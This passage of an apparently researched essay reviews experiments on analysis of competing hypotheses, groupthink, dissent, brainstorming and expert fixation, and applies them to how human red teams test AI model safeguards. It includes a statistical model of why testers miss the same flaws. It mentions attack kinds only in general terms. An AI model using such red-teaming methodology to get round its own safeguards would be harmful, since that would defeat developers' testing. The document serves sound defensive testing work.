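ACH ranks B first, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. Under probability theory, both evidence for a hypothesis and evidence against it would count. Suppose that each point on the scale doubles the probability of seeing that piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, and that the pieces are independent. If A and B started out equally likely, A would be 64 times as likely as B after the evidence, since 2^6 / 2^0 = 64.

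Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence questions are usually about a particular case, such as whether a country is building a bomb, and a single piece of evidence seldom rules out either answer.

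The ratings are also vague. Instructions for ACH don't define "consistent", so one analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. Even analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the hypotheses differently. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against hypothesis B. All three score A at −5. The first rates each item against B −2, for a total of −6, and so favours A. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, which produces a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, scores B at −3, and favours B.

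### The battleship experiment

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) ran one of the first controlled tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), for the research company MITRE. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and randomly assigned 12 of the 24 to use ACH. Everyone read about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established its cause, but the possible explanations were that the crew had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that static electricity had caused a spark, or that a gun captain had planted a device.

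Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, although the full set, as the researchers rated it, favoured static electricity. Participants generally recognised when evidence contradicted their current belief, but they gave it less weight than evidence that supported it. ACH reduced this bias only among people who had never worked as analysts.

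That is a disappointing result for a technique designed for professionals. In their review of the early work, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that the professionals were less biased to begin with, which may partly explain the result. ACH also didn't appear to make participants more willing to switch from one explanation to another. But the experiment divided just 24 people by both method and experience, so it could easily have missed a real effect or produced a false one. Two earlier experiments with military analysts, which Artner and colleagues mention, were also inconclusive, since structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.

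### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested the accuracy of 50 analysts from a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. They trained a randomly chosen half in ACH and then told them to use it. The other half did the same task before their training and could use any method they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40. They also knew which of these the man had. The correct probabilities, assuming the characteristics were independent of one another, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, in the same order. To answer well, the analysts had to take the tribes' sizes into account. On the 12 characteristics alone, the man fits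 the smallest tribe slightly better than any other, but so few people belong to it that it is the least likely of the four.

The researchers measured error as the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones. The error was 0.26 for the ACH group and 0.21 for the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random answers would have scored 0.33. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have scored about 0.14, better than either group. One reason for the poor scores is that each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

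ACH did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for analysts who didn't use ACH. But within the ACH group, those who judged usefulness well were hardly any more accurate about the tribe. Mandel and colleagues speculate that going through the evidence row by row draws attention to how useful each item is, but the crude scoring rule then discards much of that information.

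Dhami and colleagues examined what the same analysts had written while they worked. Only 5 of the 25 in the ACH group followed the rule of counting only negative evidence, and 19 counted evidence both for and against. Only 3 used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 analysts who had no training. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the correct tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer.

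The experiment tested a half-day course in ACH rather than the technique itself, since most of the trained analysts did something else. The result still matters because agencies can only benefit from ACH as analysts actually use it. Britain's own defence intelligence handbook contains a different version of the method, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a matrix of their own accord, so the experiment compared two kinds of structured analysis more than it compared structured analysis with intuition.

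### Doubtful sources and other layouts

Real analysts rarely receive exact percentages from a source they can trust completely. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge, in six invented cases, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and two informants with NATO-style reliability ratings. Participants first said what probability they assigned to each term, so the researchers could calculate what each person's own numbers implied.

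ACH brought no improvement on any measure. Both groups gave the two possibilities a combined probability above 100%, and both were much more hesitant than their own numbers justified. The six cases formed three pairs. The second case in each pair reversed the roles of the first, so a consistent person would have reversed the probabilities too. ACH users were off by 0.22 on average and the others by 0.18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among ACH users, a report that a participant considered no better than a coin toss still affected the scores about a third as much as one the participant considered certain.

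These participants were not analysts and had only a brief introduction to ACH. The cases also had no correct answers, so the researchers could measure only whether judgments were consistent. But other experiments, with different people and tasks, have produced similar results. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Whitesmith also argued that a sample below 50 does not in itself make a study too weak to detect an effect. Among 191 law students who investigated a fictional suspect, those trained in ACH did not differ from the rest in how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty, and only about a third of them reported using the matrix.

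In another experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that when two clues always occurred together, people using ACH tended to count both, even though the second added no information.

The layout of the matrix may matter as well. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, people who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw the reverse arrangement, which ACH uses, or plain text. A companion experiment raised doubts about whether analysts need ACH. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% on contrary evidence. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the reliability of the evidence changed, as they should have, but only a third of those who relied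 on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, changed theirs.

The most encouraging experiment for structured techniques compared three ways of working through a written problem online: unaided, with a typical technique in a fixed order, and with a more flexible technique called TRACE. People using TRACE produced the best reasoning, which suggests that the fixed order, rather than structure in general, may be a weakness. However, TRACE's developers ran the test, the participants were members of the public, and the grades measured the quality of the reasoning, not whether the conclusions were right.

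### Averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues improved accuracy much more with arithmetic than anyone has with ACH. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, they subtracted five percentage points from each. This reduced the average error across the 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original. Averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of this further improvement.

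Some of that gain did not come from the analysts' knowledge. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the average of many random guesses settles near 25% for each tribe, which was a fairly good answer in this task. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the four tribes more accurately as the group grew, while averaging random answers did not. So the analysts collectively had some information that their individual errors had obscured. The pooled error of 0.09 was also the only one clearly better than the 0.14 that an analyst could get by knowing nothing.

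Some evidence also comes from real intelligence work. A classified prediction market lets American analysts forecast events and see the combined forecast. Stastny and Lehner found in 2018 that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had reached conventionally on the same questions.

A red team could use the same method on questions such as how likely outsiders are to break a new filter within a month. Each tester would write down a probability before any discussion, and the team would average the estimates. This would take a few minutes and would reduce errors that differ from one tester to the next, but not errors that all of them share. If everyone on the team assumes that attackers write in English, the average will reflect that assumption as much as each estimate does.

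### Two general criticisms

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticised structured techniques in general. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) summarise the critique's two main points in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. The first is that most biases have an opposite, and a warning against one can push people into the other. For example, training courses warn analysts about overconfidence but rarely about underconfidence. Yet when Mandel and Barnes checked more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, they found the analysts underconfident. A course on overconfidence would probably have made those forecasts worse. Similarly, a tester who hears only about the danger of missing an attack may start reporting every odd reply as a serious flaw.

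Second, each added step can add random error. At every step of ACH, the analyst must judge something, such as what counts as evidence, how to divide it up, or whether a rating should be −1 or −2, and another analyst might decide differently. If two analysts had a 90% chance of agreeing at each of five independent steps, they would agree on all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Chang and colleagues call the failure to consider this added error "noise neglect".

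The experiments on ACH mostly support the second criticism, though it is not true of every procedure, because splitting a judgment into parts can also let small errors cancel out. Karvetski and Mandel's participants were slightly less consistent with ACH than without it. In the British experiment, only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. There is less direct evidence for the first criticism. The Canadian forecasts show that analysts can be underconfident, but they do not show that training caused the underconfidence.

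### The case for the techniques

Heuer did not think ACH needed this kind of test. In an online discussion in 2010, he asked whether it was not simply common sense that considering several hypotheses, and looking for evidence against them, would generally improve analysis. If an experiment did not reproduce exactly how agencies used ACH, he wrote, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment". He had also argued, in a 2009 lecture, that analysis should be judged by its quality rather than its accuracy, because a well-reasoned estimate can turn out wrong. That argument is reasonable for a single forecast, but it is weaker for an experiment like the one with the tribes, where the correct probabilities follow from the information given.

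In a RAND review of real intelligence reports, Artner and colleagues found explicit use of structured techniques in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council (which produces estimates for all the agencies), and 8 of 20 other CIA and military intelligence papers. The papers that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Analysts who did not use them often assumed that current trends would continue, the assumption that had failed in Cuba and India.

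Artner and colleagues presented this as a pilot study, and its main finding is partly true by definition, because most of the papers that used a technique used alternative scenarios, and a paper with several scenarios necessarily covers several outcomes. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique, and they did not check whether any of the predictions came true. But the review does point to a gap in the experiments. Researchers have tested ACH more than any other technique, yet none of the 18 papers explicitly used it, so its poor results may be weak evidence about scenarios or checks of assumptions.

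Stephen Coulthart reached a more favourable verdict in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. He reviewed research on 12 techniques, using a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues reject a similar conclusion about ACH in Coulthart's 2017 article, because the studies behind it were small, often lacked proper comparison groups and had mixed results. But Coulthart also found that weighing evidence well seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which is much the same as the critics' objection to ACH's scoring rule.

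Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and a third of them said they never used structured techniques. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had been trained in them or thought them valuable. He found no significant link between time pressure and use, though analysts often complain that the techniques take too long.

Gustafson gives the most persuasive defence of structured techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, arguing that they are worth having mainly because they make reasoning transparent and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A structured assessment leaves a record that others can review and compare with later events, and analysts need this feedback to improve. Gustafson also says that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, but no experiment has tested this claim.

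A record is useful in this way only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. A reviewer who read only the matrix would have misunderstood what these analysts thought. But Dhami and colleagues could spot the mismatch only because the analysts had written down their working, and a supervisor could have spotted it too and asked about it.

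### What a checklist could do for model testers

These experiments did not involve attacks, so they are only a rough guide to how a checklist would affect a red team. They do suggest that people carry out at least some of the extra steps they are told to take. Fifteen of the 25 British analysts who used ACH checked whether their conclusion depended on a doubtful assumption, but only one of the untrained analysts did. Testers given a checklist would probably try more of the things on it, such as using other languages, pictures and polite requests, and checking what the model does as well as what it writes. The TRACE results are a reason to let testers take the items in whatever order suits the problem.

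The evidence gives much less reason to let a checklist decide what the findings mean. A rule that adds up passes and failures to produce a verdict on release would repeat the weakest part of ACH. Testers would do better to ask, as in ACH's fourth step, whether they would expect the same result even if the model had a serious weakness. If the airline's testers made 400 similar attempts to obtain a stranger's booking, all of them should fail whether the safeguards block every way of obtaining one or only the way they tried. They would learn more from one attempt of a different kind, whether or not it worked.

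A larger uncertainty is whether structured techniques help people think of possibilities that nobody has listed for them. In the experiments with the battleship, the tribes and the graffiti, participants only had to choose among hypotheses the researchers supplied. Kent's analysts had to imagine Khrushchev's reasoning for themselves, and these experiments cannot show whether a structured technique would have helped them. A checklist might even make it harder to think of something new, if testers stop looking once they have completed it. A developer could test this by giving a checklist to a randomly chosen half of its testers and counting how many kinds of attack each half finds that are not on it.

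## Experiments on groups, dissent and fixed ideas

The people in the experiments on structured techniques mostly worked alone. Members of a red team talk to one another about what to try next and what a strange result means, so some of their mistakes may come from the group. Psychologists have studied how groups discourage doubt, whether an appointed dissenter helps, whether people think of more ideas together or apart, and why experts get stuck on a familiar idea. None of their subjects tested AI models, so any advice for red teams based on this work is an inference.

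### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis first outlined his theory in 1971 and built it from historical cases. He compared four American decisions that went badly with two that went well. The bad ones were the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. The good ones were the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and President Kennedy's response to the missiles in Cuba, which Kent's analysts had failed to foresee. One of Janis's critics wrote in The Psychologist that he apparently considered experiments rather sterile and artificial.

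According to Janis's theory, a group is prone to groupthink when its members are close-knit, alike in outlook and cut off from outside advice. It is also at risk if its leader pushes a favourite solution, or if it lacks an orderly way of deciding, or is under stress and short of confidence. Eight symptoms may then appear. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They also censor themselves, take silence for agreement, press dissenters to conform and shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few alternatives, neglects the risks of the one it prefers, searches selectively for information and makes no plan for failure. Janis predicted that such groups would usually make bad decisions.

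Intelligence agencies use "groupthink" more loosely than Janis did. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) uses "group think" and "mindset" for the same problem, in which a team settles too soon on one hypothesis and then looks for evidence to support it. A person working alone can make that mistake too. Janis made the stronger claim that pressure inside the group causes it.

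### What held up

Textbook writers and journalists took up groupthink theory quickly, but few researchers tested it. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, or about one a year. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

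Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies and a larger number of historical ones. The evidence for each of Janis's conditions was as follows:

| Condition | Laboratory experiments | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | No effect, or weak and mixed results | Did not predict groupthink |
| Insulation from outsiders | One study, with mixed results | Among the best predictors in one study |
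| A leader who promotes a solution | Four studies in favour, one mixed | Among the best predictors in one study |
| No methodical procedure | Three studies in favour, one with no effect | Strong link in a study that combined it with other faults of organisation |
| Members who are alike | Not tested | Among the best predictors in one study |
| Stress from an outside threat | Few studies, with mixed results | Did not predict groupthink |
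| Low self-esteem | Not tested | Little evidence either way |

In 1977, for example, Flowers tested the theory on groups playing school administrators, who had to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep discipline. Each member knew some facts that the others did not. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and Flowers trained some leaders to direct the discussion and others to leave it open. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and mentioned more of the facts, but friendship made no difference to either result.

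Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, so the most damaging result for his theory is that experiments have mostly failed to show that cohesion does harm. Other experimenters created cohesion by telling people that their personalities matched, or by promising a reward to the best group, and few found that it made decisions worse. In Leana's 1985 experiment, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they know. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies, which Esser cites, found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, but suggested that cohesion may do harm in large groups when it rests on personal liking instead of commitment to the task.

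Defenders of the theory can reply that strangers just told they are compatible are not a close-knit group. Turner and others argued in 1992 that most experimenters had not made members see themselves as a group. But the historical cases, which involve real groups, give little more support to the idea that cohesion leads to groupthink. McCauley examined eight decisions, all by cohesive groups, and classed only six as groupthink. Raven found that loyalty to President Nixon, more than liking for one another, held his circle together during the Watergate cover-up. Janis disputed this, saying that the five people who made the crucial decisions were close.

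The evidence on leaders is better. In Leana's experiment, groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to adopt it, although their members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. Anyone who saw only the decision would have overestimated how much the members agreed. Procedures also seem to matter. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking showed no symptoms of groupthink, even though most of the conditions for it were present. The researchers who studied the jury attributed this mainly to its methodical way of working. But some of the laboratory results on procedures are less impressive than they sound. For example, Turner and Pratkanis note that groups told to limit their discussion "not surprisingly" did so.

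It is much less certain whether groupthink leads to worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis concluded that few experiments had documented poor decisions, and that none had confirmed the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to defects. One reason is that some researchers, such as Flowers, did not assess the quality of the groups' solutions. Callaway and Esser did assess quality in 1984, and at first found no effect. When they regrouped the participants by how cohesive they felt, the worst decisions came from highly cohesive groups without a set procedure. This supports Janis, but it came from a second analysis, so it carries less weight than a result they had planned to test.

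The best support for the last link comes from Herek, Janis and Huth's study of 19 international crises. The more defects they found in how US presidents and their advisers reached a decision, the worse the outcome was for American interests. However, hindsight may have biased the historical accounts of how those decisions were made.

In 2005, the psychologist Robert Baron argued that researchers had failed to tie the symptoms of groupthink to Janis's special conditions because the symptoms are common in ordinary groups, including those that are not in crisis or especially close. If Baron is right, even an ordinary red team can have members who keep their doubts to themselves.

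These results suggest that a developer need not worry much if the members of a red team like one another. It is more worrying if the lead tester announces on the first day that a new filter looks solid, because others may then stop mentioning results that suggest otherwise. The lead could wait to give an opinion until everyone else has reported. The team could also agree in advance that a second person will follow up any reply nobody can explain, so that one tester does not have to persuade her colleagues that it is worth the time.

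Holding people responsible for a decision may also help. Kroon and colleagues asked groups to play prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot, and told some that they would have to account for their decisions. Those groups found it harder to agree, but they shared influence more evenly and made better, less risky decisions. A second experiment produced similar results among men but not among women.

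### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Janis recommended assigning a group member to act as devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on this remedy found that it led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody was assigned to criticise. Researchers have often tested devil's advocacy alongside dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, wrote that both techniques had improved on expert advice given without any conflict.

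The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an appointed dissenter works as well as a real one. She describes the design of one experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Participants considered a case in which someone was due compensation, and read arguments that they believed came from other participants but that the researchers had prepared. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third, person B, either agreed with them or argued for a high award. When B dissented, B was either expressing a true opinion or playing a role at the experimenter's request. B's arguments were identical in both versions, so only B's apparent sincerity differed. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original thoughts from paraphrases of others' arguments.

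Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Participants in that experiment could not tell what the advocate really believed. The researchers therefore tried three versions of the role, in which the group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know. They also counted the solutions people produced and rated their quality. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates.

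The sincere dissenter did better even than an advocate who was known to believe the assigned position. This suggests that the title of devil's advocate itself weakens an argument, because listeners can treat the objection as part of a procedure. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere challenge helps others think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

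Outside the laboratory, an assigned dissenter may also argue less forcefully. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract published in Business Standard, points out that such a person has little to gain by attacking the consensus zealously. Nemeth's experiment could not show this effect because it kept the arguments fixed, so the real difference between the two kinds of dissenter may be larger than she measured.

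Nemeth's results do not contradict Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with no organised dissent, while Nemeth compared it with a real dissenter. Both can be right if an appointed advocate is better than nothing but worse than someone who sincerely disagrees. Nemeth's broader theory, that minority views make people think more widely than majority views do, is less certain. Martin and Hewstone tested it in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving* by giving people a solution to one problem and then a second problem with a similar structure, and their result contradicted the theory.

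A dissenter's sincerity probably matters less once a red team has a working attack. An analyst who thinks the Soviets will put missiles in Cuba can only argue the point, but a tester who breaks a filter can show her colleagues the output, whether or not she expected to succeed. Before that, the team has to decide which weaknesses are worth a week's work, and a sincere doubter might be more persuasive at that stage than an appointed one.

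A developer could find such people by asking candidates to study a safeguard and write down the probability that they could break it within a month. It could then put some who gave high figures on the team, without calling them devil's advocates. A team made up entirely of such people would risk repeating the mistake of Team B, whose members all already believed that the Soviet threat was grave. The danger is smaller for a red team, because a failed attack counts against the person who predicted it would work.

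### Brainstorming alone and together

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules encouraged people to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on those of others and avoid criticism. Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim the following year by asking people to brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then combined the lists of four people who had worked alone into a "nominal group", counting repeated ideas only once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

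*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, all with two-person groups, found no difference. A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed the pattern and found larger losses in larger groups.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but that total rises with the number of ideas. Studies that used the average rating, or counted only good or original ideas, had mixed results.

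Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. They considered three explanations: people in groups may leave the work to others, fear looking foolish, or have to wait while someone else is talking. In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 in Tübingen spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the researchers to assess them personally, and others expected their ideas to be pooled and assessed together. Those who expected personal assessment produced more, but boys working alone still did much better than those in groups. Fear of judgment also reduced output when people worked alone, but a further experiment cast doubt on it as a major cause of the difference between groups and individuals. In the last experiment, they varied the waiting directly and found that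 it accounted for most of the difference.

The problem seems to arise because people forget an idea while they wait to speak, decide that it no longer seems relevant, or cannot think properly while listening. A lack of time to speak is a less likely explanation, since groups usually run out of ideas well before the end of a session.

Coulthart counted brainstorming among the techniques for intelligence analysts that research supports, while Mandel cites evidence that it reduces a group's output. Most of this disagreement is about what "brainstorming" means. People may benefit from listing many ideas before criticising any of them, but still produce fewer if they do it aloud together. Coulthart also concluded that working face to face reduces creativity, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students in intelligence studies supported him. The research therefore favours listing ideas freely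 but counts against Osborn's claim about groups.

This suggests that red-team testers should write their own lists of possible attacks, and preferably try some, before the first meeting. Giving each tester a different part of the system may also help. Harkins and Petty found that people asked for uses of an object produced more ideas when they believed that everyone else had a different object. Putting several well-known experts in the same room may reduce the number of ideas. When Collaros and Anderson told every member of a group that all the others had experience of brainstorming, the group produced fewer ideas than groups that were not told this, and its members felt more reluctant to speak.

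Testers should not necessarily work separately for the whole test. A brainstorming session lasts a few minutes, and nobody finds out whether an idea works. Testers have weeks, and what one learns from a failed attack may help another. Most of these studies also did not measure how varied the ideas were, so a longer list of attacks may not include more kinds of attack.

### Experts and familiar solutions

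The first idea that comes to mind can keep a person from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung ("mental set") effect. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied it by asking expert chess players to find the shortest win in a position. The position had two forced wins, a well-known sequence of moves and a shorter, less familiar one.

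The players soon saw the familiar sequence and said they were looking for a faster one. But their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, experts could find the shorter win. They had the skill to find it, but the first solution had directed their attention elsewhere.

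In another paper published that year, the same researchers estimated that a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players. Expertise therefore provides some protection, and these results are not a reason to replace skilled testers with beginners.

Chess may favour experts because the whole position is visible and the rules are fixed. The National Research Council cites research in which experts did better than novices on tasks with clear, well-structured cues, but no better on tasks with ambiguous ones. Testing an AI model has elements of both, since a tester usually knows at once whether the model has produced something forbidden but gets few clues about which untried approach would have worked.

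Suppose a tester broke the previous version of a model with a certain method and now has a new version to test. She may believe she is trying everything while most of her attempts are variations on that method. Telling her to be more creative may achieve little, because the chess players were already trying to find something better. Changing the tester as well as the instructions may be more effective, but the replacement would need to have learned on different systems or different kinds of attack. Another expert with the same training would probably notice the same familiar solution first, just as any strong chess player would have recognised the well-known sequence.

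The chess experiment also suggests a cheaper remedy. Players found the shorter win once the familiar one was impossible, so a red team could ban its own favourite methods for a few days and see what its members try instead. The ban would not give them knowledge they lack, such as another language, but it might reveal methods they already know and have overlooked. A developer could test this by banning the usual methods for only half its testers and bringing in a few newcomers with a different background. If the testers under the ban found as many new kinds of attack as the newcomers, habit would be a more likely explanation for the earlier misses than lack of knowledge.

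## Probability models of why testers miss the same flaws

Intelligence analysts judge which account of a hidden fact is true. They cannot look inside a foreign government, and they may wait years to learn whether they were right. AI testers, by contrast, search for at least one way to make a model fail. They can try an attack, see the result at once and try another.

Because of this difference, only some of the findings about analysts should apply to testers. The most relevant are about which possibilities people think of. Kent's staff did not consider that Khrushchev might see missiles as a deterrent, and a tester cannot try an attack that never occurs to her. Findings about how people weigh evidence may matter less. An analyst can keep believing a wrong explanation for months by discounting contrary reports, but a tester who is convinced that a filter works will still see the forbidden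 answer when an attack gets through.

Averaging, which helped the British analysts far more than ACH did, has no direct equivalent in a search. One wildly wrong estimate can spoil an average, but a failed attack only uses up one attempt and leaves other testers' findings intact. A red team can therefore include members whose attacks usually fail, as long as they sometimes find flaws that nobody else would.

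Testers do make one judgment like an analyst's, when they decide after weeks of failed attacks that a model is hard to break. They get no quick feedback on this judgment because they cannot see whether the attacks they didn't try would have worked. The research on analysts' mindsets probably applies to this judgment with little adjustment.

### Why two testers miss more than chance suggests

Two testers who each miss half of a model's flaws would miss about the same quarter of them if their misses were independent, meaning that one tester's failure to find a flaw didn't change the other's chance of missing it.

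In the 1980s, software engineers studying N-version programming worked out why separately written programs are unlikely to fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. They proved that randomly chosen programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence implies, even if the programmers never communicate.

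The same reasoning applies to people looking for flaws in a single system, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Let a(x) be the chance that tester A misses flaw x, and b(x) the chance that tester B misses it. If they work separately, the chance that both miss that particular flaw is a(x) × b(x). For a flaw picked at random, the chance is

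P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where E[a] and E[b] are the testers' average miss rates. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if A and B tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. For two testers with identical strengths and weaknesses, it equals the variance of a, which is above zero unless every flaw is equally hard to find.

Littlewood and Miller had already extended the theory to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). A problem that is hard for one team may then be easy for the other, so they are less likely to fail together. The covariance between the difficulties the two teams face can be negative, in which case a pair of testers will both miss fewer flaws than if their failures were independent.

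In a hypothetical example, half of a model's flaws are of kinds familiar to its in-house testers. Each in-house tester misses 10% of the familiar flaws and 90% of the rest. An outsider's miss rates are the reverse, so both kinds of tester miss half of all the flaws on average.

| | Familiar flaws (half) | Unfamiliar flaws (half) | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider misses | 10% | 90% | 50% |
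| One outsider misses | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Two insiders both miss | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| An insider and an outsider both miss | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If testers missed flaws independently, both testers in either pair would miss a given flaw 25% of the time. The covariance adds 16 percentage points for the two insiders and subtracts 16 for the mixed pair. If an insider misses a flaw, there is a 90% chance that the flaw is unfamiliar, so a second insider will miss it 82% of the time.

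A developer using only insiders would need 17 of them to do as well as one insider and one outsider. If insiders missed all unfamiliar flaws instead of 90% of them, no number of insiders would be enough.

An outsider can help even if they are a worse tester than the insider. An outsider who missed 95% of the familiar flaws and 40% of the unfamiliar ones would be clearly worse on average, yet the outsider and an insider would both miss only 23% of all flaws. But if the outsider missed all the familiar flaws and 85% of the unfamiliar ones, both would miss 43%, slightly more than two insiders would, even though the covariance would still be negative. As Littlewood and Popov's team pointed out, the best mix depends on how good the testers are and how much they differ.

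### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted this method, called capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. In the simplest version, the estimated total number of faults is the number one inspector found times the number a second inspector found, divided by the number both found.

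Suppose the model in the example has 100 flaws. Two insiders find 50 each, and on average 41 of these are the same, so they find 59 in all. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61. The developer would conclude that only two flaws remain, when 41 do. The insiders' results overlap so much because they are good at finding the same things, but under the formula, a large overlap means that they have found nearly everything.

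For the insider and the outsider, the estimate is too high rather than too low. They also find 50 flaws each but share only nine, so they find 91 in all. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 9 ≈ 278, which implies that 187 flaws remain, when only nine do. A developer who relied on these estimates would wrongly conclude that the worse team had missed fewer flaws.

In real inspections, capture-recapture estimates of the number of faults have mostly been too low, which is falsely reassuring. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that estimates tended to be low especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, because software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions. But in *Evaluation of capture-recapture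 models*, a study of real requirements documents, estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

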